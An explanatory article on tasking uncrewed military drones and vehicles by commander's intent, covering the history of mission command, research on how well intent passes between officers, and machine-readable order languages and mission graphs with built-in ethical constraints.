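# Tasking uncrewed military systems by commander's intent, constraints and rules of engagement

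## What does it mean to task a machine by intent instead of procedure?

In mission command, the superior states the purpose, outcome and limits of an operation, and the subordinate chooses the method. Armies developed it for people, but the American armed forces now want to direct uncrewed vehicles, especially small drones, in a similar way. An officer would give a group of vehicles an objective and some limits, and software would decide which vehicle goes where, by which route and when. This is goal-level tasking, as opposed to giving a machine routes, steps or control inputs. An order written for people leaves a lot unsaid because trained readers can fill in the rest, but someone has to spell out those details for software.

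### Mission command and its Prussian origin

After Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, Prussian reformers looked for a way to command large armies across wide battlefields. They came to think an officer on the spot often had a better picture of the fighting than the general staff. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, held that no plan extended with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He therefore wanted superiors to issue only the most essential orders and leave tactical detail to their subordinates. The method is called *Auftragstaktik* in German, roughly "mission tactics", and the German army wrote it into its regulations in 1888.

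The American version keeps the core of this. In the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), the doctrine manual that supplies most of the definitions below, mission command is an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". The U.S. Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023) says more bluntly that commanders direct "what" and "why", and their subordinates devise "how". Ulysses S. Grant's letter to William T. Sherman in April 1864, during the American Civil War, is an example of this approach. Grant told Sherman to break up Johnston's army and get as far as he could into the enemy's interior, and added that he did not propose to lay down a plan of campaign for him. But he asked to see Sherman's own plan as early as possible. Sherman sent it within the week, restating Grant's aim in his own words.

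Subordinates were never free to decide everything themselves. When German columns drove through the Ardennes in May 1940, some commanders found their assigned routes too restrictive and neglected march discipline, which endangered the whole force's timetable. On the second day, General von Kleist blamed the trouble on lower-level leaders making their own decisions, and threatened offenders with the death penalty if the trouble got worse. The U.S. Army draws the lesson that the right amount of control varies within a single operation. For example, the landing phase of an air assault needs precise synchronisation, while the ground manoeuvre that follows needs much less.

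### The parts of an order

A small invented mission illustrates the parts. Villagers must cross a river to reach safety. The commander prefers the bridge but would accept either of two fords, one upstream and one downstream. Nobody knows yet which of the three crossings people can use. Three unarmed reconnaissance aircraft have until 06:00 to find out, and they must stay out of the airspace over a hospital and over an artillery area.

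The best-known part of such an order is the commander's intent. American joint doctrine and the Army manual both define it as a short, plain statement of "the purpose of the operation and the desired military end state". It should let subordinates act without further orders when the plan fails. The Army wants it kept to a paragraph short enough for soldiers two echelons down to remember.

The purpose is the reason for the operation, which here is to get the villagers out safely. The Army asks for a purpose broader than the flight itself so that a subordinate can see why the mission matters to higher command. Key tasks are "those significant activities the force must perform as a whole". In the example, they are to establish the condition of the bridge and, if necessary, of the fords. Key tasks do not belong to any particular unit, so someone still has to assign them.

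The end state is the set of conditions the commander wants to hold when the operation is over. For the reconnaissance flight, the commander should have a trustworthy answer at 06:00 about where the villagers can cross. This end state is slightly unusual because nothing on the ground has to change.

Other parts of the order set limits. A control measure is "a means of regulating forces or warfighting functions", and the Army's examples range from an entire operation order to a single checkpoint. Many are symbols on a map, such as boundaries and airspace measures, and these are always binding. The two closed blocks of airspace and the 06:00 deadline are both control measures. Rules of engagement (ROE) are directives that specify when, where, how and against whom force may be used. They can authorize force as well as restrict it. A no-strike list identifies places and objects, such as hospitals,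 that are protected from attack.

These last items are easy to confuse. The hospital in the example would be on the no-strike list, but the list only forbids attacking it. A separate airspace measure keeps unarmed aircraft from flying overhead. A human pilot would probably stay clear even without that measure, but a program given only the no-strike list would have no rule against flying an unarmed aircraft over the building.

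Definitions of intent also differ, even within the United States. The joint definition names purpose and end state. The Army lets commanders add key tasks, where an older American formula had "method". The Air Force describes guidance and intent together as covering the outcome, the purpose and general guidelines, which include constraints and restraints. (In American planning, a constraint is something the force must do and a restraint is something it must not do. Engineers use "constraint" for both.) So an engineer who asks for "the commander's intent" may get restrictions such as closed airspace along with the goal from one service, but may have to look for them elsewhere in another service's order. People also misread intent statements, even after years of shared training, but they usually know to check the map as well.

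### Four levels of tasking

A person can task a vehicle at four levels, and real systems often mix them. The person specifies less about the flight in each successive row of the table.

| Level | What the human supplies for the bridge and the fords | What the human no longer specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Control inputs | Stick, throttle and camera movements for each aircraft, second by second | Nothing |
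| Waypoints | A list of positions, heights and times for each aircraft, and where to point the camera | Steering and throttle |
| Named task | "Inspect the bridge" to one aircraft, "inspect the upstream ford" to another | The route, the viewing angles, the number of passes |
| Goal with limits | "Report by 06:00 where the villagers can cross, preferably the bridge; keep out of both closed areas" | Which aircraft goes where, in what order, and when to stop looking at one crossing and move to the next |

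Suppose fog covers the bridge at 05:20. A pilot flying the aircraft by remote control sees the fog on the video, tries a lower pass, gives up and turns towards a ford. That works well, but it requires one pilot for each aircraft and a radio link that never drops.

An aircraft following waypoints flies over the fog on schedule and returns with images of fog. It avoids the hospital only because the person who drew the route did. The hospital isn't in the aircraft's instructions, so if an operator hastily adds a waypoint on the far side, the autopilot will fly straight over the hospital unless someone has separately loaded the closed area.

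When an operator assigns a named task, the software draws the route, so closed areas have to exist as data. If fog prevents an inspection, the aircraft either reports that the inspection has failed or circles until its fuel runs low. Either way, a human has to decide what happens next.

At the goal level, the software can make that decision. It might send the aircraft on to a ford and bring it back to the bridge at 05:45, or bring in a second aircraft. If each crossing gets one visit and the order of visits counts, there are sixty ways to share three crossings among three aircraft, even before considering routes or timing. An operator working with goals leaves all sixty open, rather than picking one and drawing its waypoints, and so has to give the software some basis for choosing among them.

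Tasking by goal therefore removes some of the human's work but adds other work. A pilot flying by hand could look at the water and judge whether a crossing was usable, without needing a definition. For a goal-level mission, somebody has to write down before take-off what counts as usable, including how deep the water can be, who will cross, and whether they will be on foot or in vehicles. They also have to specify how sure the software must be before it reports a crossing.

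The level of an order does not depend on the medium that carries it. *Team Players*, Strachan's trade-press survey of such tools, describes Anura, a product of the American company Primordial Labs that lets a user task uncrewed systems by voice. A spoken "turn left" would still be a control input. The survey also repeats a sample order from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the forces: shadow a vessel at twenty kilometres and avoid radar exposure. This order gives a task and two limits but no purpose. If the vessel enters a crowded harbour, the order doesn't help decide whether to follow it, wait outside or go home. A human officer who received it would want to ask why the vessel mattered.

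### Why armed forces want goal-level tasking

In public, officials most often argue from the number of soldiers it takes to operate drones. At a meeting of the Association of the United States Army in October 2025, reported in Defense One's *The Army wants drones that understand ‘commander’s intent’* (2025), Major General Clair Gill said that the Army had finished a draft strategy for uncrewed aircraft, and that the days of an operator with "hands on the sticks all the time" were gone. Brigadier General Travis McIntosh of the 101st Airborne Division said that a drone ambush takes four soldiers: one to fly, one to guard, one to carry the equipment and one to set up the antennas. He called this "the wrong math". He said autonomy would be useful once soldiers could fly drones "by command, not by pilot", and the drones could "understand commander's intent".

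One division builds a training drone for $740, compared with about $2,500 for commercial models. At that price, the crew costs more than the aircraft. According to the U.S. Army unit handbook *Small Unmanned Aircraft System Airspace Management and Control*, each manoeuvre brigade will soon employ hundreds of uncrewed aircraft. At four soldiers per aircraft, flying 200 at once would require 800 soldiers.

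On 13 January 2026, the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in awards for software that translates a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions that machines can carry out (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) is holding the competition with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) and the Navy. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the aim is to let a single servicemember without special training give broad commands to a whole group of vehicles, whereas one vehicle now needs at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks.

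The vehicles would also come from different makers, each with its own control software. A second Pentagon solicitation, for Swarm Forge, required this mix. At its Crucible event, planned for the summer of 2026, each swarm was to have at least four aircraft operating at once, with command and autonomy software from several vendors. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that officials wanted to see "end-to-end autonomous completion" of missions such as reconnaissance or targeting. All of these statements are good evidence of what the forces want to buy, but little evidence of whether anyone can supply it.

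Goal-level tasking also does not remove the problem of keeping large numbers of aircraft apart. The U.S. Army's *3rd Combat Aviation Brigade Innovates Airspace Management for Congested Battlespace* describes units that have to keep thousands of small drones clear of helicopters at low altitude. A person who draws every route can keep the routes apart, but when software draws them, separation has to come from control measures that every vehicle's software interprets the same way.

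Jammed radio links are another reason to task a machine by intent. The U.S. Army tells commanders to assume that communications will fail at times, and to write orders that subordinates can still carry out when they do. The U.S. Air Force wants its people to be able to execute missions when cut off from higher-level decision makers. Both services had human subordinates in mind, and it is disputed whether their reasoning applies to machines. The point about communications does apply, because an aircraft flown by remote control inputs needs a continuous two-way link, and jamming ends its mission.

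But an aircraft on waypoints can also fly through radio silence, so jamming alone justifies only an autopilot. The case for goals depends on the situation changing during the jamming, as when fog covers the bridge and nobody can redirect the aircraft by radio. The prize announcement bases its case on the growing size of the fleet and does not mention jamming. In it, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, also asks that the human "always" keep a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why. That request is reasonable but hard to meet when the link is down.

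The oldest reason to task by intent is that circumstances can change after launch. The American *Field Service Regulations* of 1905 advised officers to stress the objective and avoid detailed instructions about how to achieve it when an order would take a long time to arrive, or when they could not foresee the circumstances in which a subordinate would carry it out. The advice still makes sense for a drone that takes off at 04:30 and reaches the river at 05:20.

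Referring every surprise to a superior causes delay even when the radio works. The Air Force's example is Bihac in Bosnia, where French troops of a United Nations force came under artillery fire on 12 March 1994. Two NATO attack aircraft arrived within minutes, but the UN official whose approval they needed took several hours to decide. He eventually agreed, but the mission was cancelled because of bad weather, communication problems and the difficulty of finding the targets again. The case shows that waiting can lose an opportunity. It is a weaker argument for delegating the decision to bomb, because there are good reasons to limit that authority to a few people. A decision such as which ford to look at next is much easier to delegate.

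### Three things to encode

In the prize announcement, Donovan asks for plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". His list comes close to a specification, the formal statement of goals, constraints and preferences that the machine works from. But the list does not include purpose as a separate item, and a subordinate uses the purpose to judge when a task is no longer worth doing. If the villagers have already left by another road, a report on the bridge is useless even if it arrives on time.

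A specification for the river mission has to state a goal, prohibitions and permissions. The software tests the goal by the outcome, checking whether the commander has a reliable answer about a crossing at 06:00. Prohibitions and permissions apply at every moment of the flight. Flying over the hospital for even one minute breaks the order, however good the mission's photographs are. A permission allows the aircraft to fly somewhere but does not require it to.

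The statement of what to prefer ranks only the plans that would pass both of those tests. It is usually the vaguest part of an order. "The bridge is the first choice" may mean that the villagers should use the bridge if it is sound, that the aircraft should look at it first, or that the aircraft should keep looking at it through the fog while the time for checking the fords runs out. The written order does not settle which meaning is intended, so a staff officer would ask.

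Putting content under the wrong heading leads to bad plans. If an engineer enters the bridge as a requirement, nothing in the tasking directs the software to visit the fords, and at 06:00 the commander learns only that the bridge is down. If the engineer enters avoiding the hospital airspace as a preference, the software may choose a plan that crosses it to save four minutes.

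## How well does a commander's intent pass between people?

Officers misread each other's orders too, so judging a machine's mistakes requires a human error rate for comparison. Lawrence Shattuck, a U.S. Army officer who taught at West Point, tested whether company commanders would respond to a surprise as their battalion commander wanted. About half of the responses satisfied the battalion commander, and a third passed a stricter count. Shattuck published the results in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000) and, with David Woods of Ohio State University, in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (2000).

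Shattuck splits the process into four steps. The senior commander formulates the intent and communicates it, then the subordinate interprets and implements it. He writes that American officer schools gave students practice in formulating intent but almost none in the other three steps. A commander writes the statement of intent before the fighting, with a particular battle in mind, but subordinates mostly use it later, in a situation the commander did not foresee.

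### Thirty-two surprises

Four active-duty battalions took part: two of armour, one of mechanised infantry and a ground cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order, with maps, to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to write the battalion's order, including a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders based on that intent, and they briefed their plans back to him before the test began.

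An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something kept the company from completing its task, but the company could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company had finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. With two reports for each of the sixteen company commanders, there were 32 episodes.

The battalion commander first described what he expected his company commanders to do. Each company commander then reasoned aloud about the same report in front of a video camera. The battalion commander watched the recording and judged whether the response matched his intent. Former battalion commanders also watched and commented as neutral observers.

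The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses, or 53%. Shattuck discounted six of these. In three, the company commander had stayed in place, as his superior wished, but only because he had misread the information. In the other three, the battalion commander had accepted a decision substantially different from his own because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34% of the 32.

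### What counted as a match

Discounting the three lucky responses makes sense, because a company commander who stays put by mistake has not understood the intent. The case for discounting the three loose matches is weaker. Keith Stewart, a Canadian defence researcher, reviews the experiment in *Command Intent*, a collection edited by Stouffer and Farley (2008). He points out that battalion commanders seem to have compared each response with their own preferred course of action. They could have applied a more generous test by asking whether the response fell within their intent.

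Suppose fog hides the bridge, and the commander expects an aircraft to check the upstream ford next. A subordinate sends it to the downstream ford instead. That doesn't match the commander's plan, but the commander could still learn by 06:00 where the villagers can cross.

With the three loose matches included, the score is 14 of 32, or 44%. Stewart suggests that some of the 15 responses the battalion commanders rejected may also have been within their intent, but nobody asked the commanders. He adds that the quality of a subordinate's decision does not prove whether the subordinate understood the intent. An officer can understand exactly what the commander wants and still fail to find a workable way to do it.

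The sample is also small, at 32 episodes. If the episodes were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 36% to 69% for the 53% figure and from about 20% to 52% for the 34% figure. The real uncertainty is greater because the episodes weren't independent. Each company commander supplied two, and each battalion commander judged eight.

The investigator deliberately wrote the reports so that following the plan would no longer be enough, so the figures also don't measure how often officers understand their orders in general. When the plan holds, a subordinate can do well without understanding the intent. The exercise was also on paper, in garrison, with two weeks of preparation. Nobody was tired or under fire, and nobody had to carry out the decision he described. Those conditions probably helped the company commanders, though the artificial setting may also have made some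 of them less careful. A fair comparison with a machine would give it similar surprises and score its answers by the same rule.

### Why the responses went wrong

The company commanders who matched their superior's intent began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and to procedures in the battalion order, and they recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who failed to match the intent generally did not mention the intent statement.

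Some of them also stuck rigidly to procedure and would not leave their assigned mission, even when a major, unexpected event on an adjacent part of the battlefield endangered the battalion's larger aim. Others misjudged the information they had and did not work reports on enemy units into their picture of the battle. A few would not act until they had more information. One officer decided to move his company when there was too little time, and the enemy would have hit his flank on the way.

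Shattuck and Woods note that Woods and other colleagues had earlier seen a similar pair of errors in nuclear power plants. Some operators followed the rules by rote when the situation called for something else, and others improvised without knowing enough to do it well.

Another cause was that some battalion and company commanders disagreed about the meaning of doctrinal terms such as "delay". In army doctrine, a delay is an operation in which a force under pressure gives up ground to gain time. A company commander who understands the term differently may hold ground that his superior expects him to give up. Neither officer has a reason to ask, because both think the order is clear.

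Shattuck attributes most of these errors to "some" or "a few" commanders without counting them, so it is hard to tell which errors mattered most. Several had little to do with how the intent was worded. A better statement would not have helped the officer who got his times and distances wrong. Route-planning software should avoid that error, but it could easily repeat the error of following procedure too rigidly if its designers gave it no way to detect that an assigned task no longer served the larger aim.

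### What commanders write down

In 1993, Gary Klein, an American psychologist who studies decision making, presented an analysis of intent statements from the U.S. Army. He collected 97 statements, which ranged from 21 to 484 words, with most between 76 and 200. Stewart cites a separate count of 35 statements, only five of which contained an "anti-goal", Klein's term for an outcome the commander does not want. The 35 may be a subset of the 97 that Klein examined more closely, but this is a guess, and the five should not be treated as a share of the 97.

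Long intent statements tend to fill up with instructions on how to carry out the mission. One brigade commander at the Army's National Training Center in California took pride in his intent statements, but he spent most of a long one telling each subordinate unit what to do, including which hill to secure and where to block the enemy. When a battalion commander asked him to clarify the battalion's mission, he replied that if the battalion got its task wrong, another task force would not be able to get through. This gave the battalion commander a reason for the task that he could use even if the plan for the hill failed.

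Shattuck and Woods describe the problem using a distinction from an artificial intelligence textbook, in which the solution to a problem can be a path (a series of steps) or a state (a condition to reach). Under Army doctrine, commanders should describe a state, but the method sections in the experiment were often specific enough to prescribe a path. A path can include a detour around an obstacle the planner expected, but it doesn't help a subordinate who meets an unexpected one. If the subordinate has a description of the end state, they can still look for another way to reach it.

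This criticism is slightly at odds with the experiment, because the investigator designed the surprises so that the battalions' intent statements would still contain enough information to guide a response. If they did, most of the failures came from how company commanders read and applied the statements, or from not consulting them at all.

The missing anti-goals are a different sort of gap. At the river, an anti-goal might be that the aircraft must not frighten villagers away from the crossings by flying low over them. Neither the closed airspace nor the 06:00 deadline rules out such flights. Officers don't seem to regard the omission as a fault. In an Australian survey that Stewart cites, army officers rated anti-goals the least important of eight features of an intent statement. When British researchers asked 103 military personnel what a statement should include, no category of answer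 corresponded to anti-goals. Commanders can usually leave anti-goals out because they expect a trained subordinate to know what would be unwelcome.

### What the order leaves unwritten

Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, two Canadian defence researchers, built a theory of command around that expectation. They define intent as "an aim or purpose along with all of its associated connotations". They divide it into explicit intent, which the commander states in a written or spoken order or in answer to questions, and implicit intent, which the commander leaves unsaid but assumes the subordinate will understand.

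Pigeau and McCann divide implicit intent into three layers. One comes from personal experience, another from military doctrine and tradition, and the broadest from national culture, including moral values. They draw intent as a pyramid with explicit intent as the small tip, because they think the implicit layers have more influence. In the collection edited by Stouffer and Farley, the Canadian researchers Bryant, Blais and Baranski object that nobody has shown the layers to have those relative sizes. They also doubt that anyone can separate the layers cleanly, since armed forces are themselves products of a culture.

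The distinction is useful even if the pyramid is wrong, because a written order contains only the explicit part. A human pilot who reads "villagers" draws on their upbringing to assume that some will be old and some will be small children, and so looks for shallower water than soldiers would need.

Marine Corps University's training lesson *The Cmdr's Intent* teaches that the length and detail of an intent statement depend mainly on how long the commander has worked with subordinates and staff, and on their collective operational experience. This implies that a commander with a new team should write more. But in Shattuck's experiment, the company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and the data showed no link between time served and success. Sixteen officers are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Months in a job may also matter less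 than how much of that time the two officers spend explaining their reasoning to each other.

### Later measurements and training

Researchers have since tried to measure shared intent without asking a commander to judge each decision. Andrew Leggatt tried this during a multinational headquarters exercise with staff in several countries. More than 100 participants read short statements, like those a subordinate might use to summarise the plan, and marked each one true or false in light of the commander's intent. The exercise commander helped to write the statements. In a separate analysis of the same exercise, Philip Farrell found that participants classified about 70% of the statements correctly, which was better than guessing.

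According to Stewart, Leggatt found that teams closest to the commander in the organisation did better than the others. They were better at rejecting false statements but no better at recognising true ones. Participants in the countries where English was not the main language scored lower but were just as confident. They may have scored lower because they had trouble with the wording of the test, but if they misunderstood the intent, they seem not to have known it.

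Thomas, Pierce and colleagues (2007), in *Interpreting Commander's Intent*, used a version of this test in an American-Singaporean exercise to find out whether better communication software would help. They scored participants with signal detection theory, which separates real discrimination from a mere habit of answering "true":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true statements that a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false statements they accept. The function z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepts true and false statements equally often scores zero.

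Thomas and colleagues expected the group with video conferencing, shared maps and joint document editing to score higher than the group with basic chat and email, but it scored lower. The groups also differed in experience. About two thirds of those with basic tools had served in peacekeeping or similar operations, compared with 7 of the 38 people in the other group who answered the question. Because the exercise was about peace enforcement, this difference could explain the result as well as any distraction from the extra tools could.

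Subordinates can also agree with each other about their superior's intent and be wrong. In an Australian army experiment, Peter Murphy asked commanders to rank four possible reactions to an event by how well they fitted the superior's intent. In one case, three subordinates largely agreed with each other but not with their superior. Three aircraft could agree in the same way simply because they run the same software.

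Some evidence suggests that training helps. *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) reports a trial of a folding card that guides a leader through "what if" questions with subordinates. The leader describes a situation, changes one detail, asks what the subordinates would do and why, and then explains how their answers fit the intent. In the trial, 166 soldiers in 49 teams did this for 45 to 75 minutes. Afterwards, subordinates' questionnaire answers matched their leaders' more closely than before, and 70% of participants reported learning something about the leader's intent.

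The trial had no control group, so some of the gain may have come simply from talking for an hour or from answering the questionnaire a second time. The researchers also formed some of the teams at random that day and assigned one soldier in each to play the commander. Strangers have a lot to learn about each other in their first hour, so a unit that has served together for a year might gain less. Orvis and colleagues measured agreement on a questionnaire straight after the session, but did not test whether the soldiers would make better decisions when a plan failed.

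## How is an order written so that a machine can read it?

Soldiers can close part of the gap between an order and its intent by discussing the order for an hour. Software has only the data in the order, so engineers have spent about twenty years deciding what that data should be. Some write a grammar for orders, treating each one as a sentence. Others treat an order as a graph, in which each phase of a mission has a branch for every way it can end. Both methods express places, times and sequences quite well, but express little of the order's purpose.

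### Who, what, where, when and why

Military staffs already divide a task into who does what, where, when and why. A battle management language (BML) is a restricted, unambiguous language for writing military orders and reports so that software can process them. BML designers usually start from these "5Ws".

The five parts are still too ambiguous for a computer. Tolk, Blais and colleagues (2009), in *Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages*, point out that "where" can mean where the unit is, where the action happens, or both. For an aircraft with a good camera, the two may be kilometres apart. Software given an order to inspect the upstream ford, with the ford's coordinates attached, cannot determine whether the aircraft has to fly there or only point its camera there. The difference matters if closed airspace lies next to the ford.

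A grammar reduces such ambiguity by fixing which parts an order must have and how they fit together. One such grammar, the Command and Control Lexical Grammar (C2LG), is the work of Michael Hieb and Ulrich Schade, who extended it to the commander's intent in *Formalizing command intent through development of a command and control grammar* (2007). Its basic rule for giving someone a task is:

OB → Taskverb Tasker Taskee (Affected) Where Start-When (End-When) Why (Mod) Label

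OB stands for a basic order expression, which assigns one task. The arrow means the item on the left consists of the parts on the right, and round brackets mark the optional parts. The tasker gives the order and the taskee carries it out. "Affected" is whoever the task acts on, such as an enemy unit, and "Mod" is a modifier. The label names the task so that other lines can refer to it.

In one example, a battalion orders its A company to block at a line on the map called Tulip. The order begins `block BTL COY-A at phase line Tulip`, followed by the latest start time and the task's label. The example leaves out "Why", although the rule doesn't put it in brackets to mark it as optional.

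C2LG is a lexical functional grammar, in which the dictionary entry for each verb lists what a sentence with that verb needs. A sentence is complete if it has everything the verb requires, so "block" without a place would be incomplete. It is coherent if it has nothing the verb cannot use, so "return to base" with an enemy unit as the affected party would be incoherent. Software can check an order for completeness and coherence before sending it.

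Hieb and Schade wanted orders to be unambiguous enough for automatic processing but expressive enough to convey the commander's goals and concept of operations. They argued that exchanging entries in a shared database model, the usual method at the time, was not expressive enough. A grammar allows richer statements, but completeness and coherence are tests of form, so an intent statement can pass both and still contain nothing a planner can calculate with.

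*Construal level theory in the design of informational systems* (McDermott and Folds, 2022) describes a related proposal by Gustavsson and colleagues. The proposal divides intent into an expanded purpose, key actions, a desired end state and a set of "expressives". The first three closely follow the U.S. Army's definition, and the expressives convey intent the other three do not cover.

### From C-BML to C2SIM

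Armed forces first wanted these languages for simulations. A staff training with a computer simulation wants to give it the same order they would give a real unit, but without a shared language somebody has to retype the order. In 2006 NATO set up a group called MSG-048 to investigate whether a Coalition Battle Management Language (C-BML) could connect the command systems of several countries to their simulations.

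The Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization (SISO), an international standards body, planned to develop C-BML in three phases: a data model, then a formal grammar, then an ontology (a formal vocabulary that defines concepts and the relations between them). The plan began with the kind of database model that Hieb and Schade had found too limited to express intent.

SISO published the first phase of C-BML as a standard in 2014. In 2020 it approved a successor, C2SIM, which combines C-BML's functions with those of a separate language for describing a simulation's starting situation. C2SIM is built around an ontology. A project starting in 2026 would use C2SIM, and C-BML matters mainly because it appears in older systems and papers.

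A shared language standardises the form of a message but not what the receiver does with it. Tolk and colleagues write that C-BML "does not and cannot mandate how a plan is implemented in a system". Each simulation has its own programmed behaviour for "block" or "attack", so two simulations can accept the same order and carry it out differently. The same could happen with two makes of drone in the mixed swarms that the Pentagon wants.

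### What a robot needs in addition

A subordinate who can plan needs only the name of the task. Tolk and colleagues connect this with *Auftragstaktik*, since the subordinate chooses the method. A robot that cannot plan may need the same task broken into steps that individual vehicles can execute. Tolk and colleagues want one language to serve both, so an order in Battle Management Language (BML) may be anything from a goal to a list of waypoints.

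In the early 2010s, researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer FKIE used BML to command mixed teams of ground robots and small aircraft. An operator could give an order to the whole team, but a single vehicle cannot execute an order meant for a team, so the researchers added software to split the orders into tasks for single vehicles and schedule them. Company commanders and their staffs do that work in an infantry battalion. A later NATO group, MSG-145, worked on bringing C2SIM into operational use and explored an extension for autonomous systems, which suggests that a vocabulary written for military units did not cover all the information a robot needs.

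Robots also need prohibitions spelled out. A company commander who sees a phase line on the map knows without being told whether to stop there. Tolk and colleagues conclude that when one machine tasks another, the order has to express such limits as "negative tasks", for example "do not cross phase line alpha". They also separate objectives to accomplish from outcomes to avoid. The difference matters little to people, but software can mark an objective as accomplished and move on, whereas it has to keep checking for an outcome it must avoid until the order expires. The distinction also gives an order a place for anti-goals, which American commanders rarely write down.

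Times are fairly easy to encode. Besides clock times, the language can use relations between events, such as one ending before another starts or taking place during it, so "Photograph the ford before reporting on it" needs no clock time. Conditions about the state of the operation are much harder to encode. Tolk and colleagues give the example of an attack that may start only if the logistical situation is sufficient. Somebody has to turn "sufficient" into quantities of fuel and ammunition, which depend on the terrain, the weather, the enemy and the training of the soldiers.

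A proposed decision matrix covers events that might interrupt a task. It lists what a unit may be doing, what may happen meanwhile, and what the unit should then do. For the river mission, one entry could be that if fog closes in during the bridge inspection, the unit goes to the upstream ford. In 2009, command systems held doctrine and rules of engagement as free text, while simulations held them as programmed states and transitions. The matrix would connect the two, and a planner could use it to check whether a simulation behaves as the order requires. It would also have to identify whose rules apply, since the sender and the receiver may have different ones. But it can only cover events that its writer has thought of, and Shattuck's company commanders got into trouble with events that nobody had planned for.

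Reports sent back to headquarters have a similar problem. A scout might report seeing about a dozen soldiers, probably hostile, near a bridgehead. Tolk and colleagues note that such a message has several interpretations, and that the language must represent ambiguous information in an unambiguous form. An aircraft's report that a ford is "probably passable" combines the depth of the water, the quality of the view and the needs of the people crossing into one judgment. A useful report would give the estimated depth, its margin of error and the time of the observation in separate fields, so that headquarters can decide whether the ford is passable.

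### Missions as graphs

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, tested their first autonomous underwater vehicle, Phoenix, at sea in the mid-1990s. A separate onboard computer running Prolog, a language for logical inference, filled the role of a submarine's commander. It worked, but they came to believe that nobody could, in general, prove this kind of reasoning correct for a given mission. For Phoenix's successor, Aries, they used a fixed set of phases with fixed transitions between them, so the number of possible paths was finite and they could check every one.

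*Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020) describes a later form of this approach. Each phase of a mission has a goal, which can end in success, failure or exception. For example, if the goal is to deploy the vehicle, success moves the mission to the next phase, failure moves it to troubleshooting or recovery, and an exception moves it to a phase in which the vehicle holds and waits for instructions.

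The team added the exception, which they call "constraint" in some papers, in the early 2010s because larger and more powerful robots needed ethical limits that applied during the mission. According to *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017), the exception can mean that completing the phase would be unethical, that time has run out, or that the vehicle cannot determine whether it has succeeded.

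A single exception branch leads to the same next phase even when the problems need different responses. If fog hides the bridge, the aircraft cannot tell whether the bridge is sound and should probably try a ford. If its route to the bridge would enter the hospital airspace, it needs another route to the bridge. A designer can avoid this by dividing the inspection into smaller goals, but that makes the graph bigger.

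Ordinary setbacks don't cause a transition. If an engine doesn't start, the vehicle keeps trying, and the goal counts as failed only when the failure is final, so someone has to specify when to give up. The team at first restricted loops because they make proofs difficult, but later allowed them if each had a time limit.

An analyst writes the mission in Brutzman and colleagues' Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), which uses a structured vocabulary close to naval terms. Software can convert an AVCL mission into the command languages of different robots. As a test of clarity, Brutzman and colleagues suggest that the officer who has to approve the mission should be able to say that his or her own team could carry it out without the robot. The test is sensible because an officer can be responsible only for an order that he or she understands.

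### Checking an order before launch

Software translates the AVCL mission into a Mission Execution Ontology so that it can be checked automatically. The ontology defines concepts such as mission, goal, constraint, vehicle and vehicle feature. It stores a mission as short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, for example "inspect-bridge, on success, report-bridge". Protégé, an ontology editor, checks the statements for contradictions, and an analyst can query them in a language called SPARQL. One of the team's queries retrieves the branches of each goal in a mission, which makes it easier to spot a goal that has no next step.

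*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes relations that software can use for such checks. "canExecute" means that a vehicle can complete a certain goal, and "canIdentify" means that it can recognise when it is about to violate a certain constraint. From these, the software can verify that the proposed vehicles can carry out the mission's goals, that no path through the mission has a vehicle ignoring a constraint, and that at least one path might achieve the goals. If a commander assigns an aircraft without a night camera to the bridge at night, this check could reject the order before take-off.

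However, the proof covers only what the ontology states, and it depends on those statements being true. The ontology does not include the conditions for success and failure or the conditions that show a violation is imminent. The team leaves these to text and diagrams written for developers and commanders. A person enters "canIdentify" as true, so the software can prove that an aircraft which recognises the edge of the hospital airspace will have a branch to follow when it gets there, but not that the aircraft will recognise the edge. Brutzman and colleagues openly assume that it will, and they also assume that whoever wrote the mission plan has already resolved any conflict between ethical priorities.

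The ontology's language, OWL, creates further problems. It treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false. If a rule requires every goal to have a failure branch and the analyst forgets one, the software may infer that an unlisted branch exists and report no error. OWL also allows two names to refer to the same thing. If a mission may have only one landing site and the file lists two, the software may infer that they are the same site. These assumptions are reasonable for information scattered across the web but poor for checking an order for mistakes, so the team has been looking at another language, SHACL, to avoid them.

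### Four naval missions

Brutzman and colleagues applied the method to four invented missions, each harder than the one before.

In the first scenario, a sailor has fallen overboard. An unmanned vehicle launches, finds the sailor, tracks him until he is safe, then returns. The ship is close by, so a person can order the vehicle to stand off or take manual control if it gets in the way of the rescue. In the second scenario, the vehicle finds and tracks a lifeboat beyond the horizon. Communications may fail, so the order has to include default behaviour. The vehicle also has to plan for running low on fuel. The researchers found that several constraints could apply at once but that combining them took careful thought.

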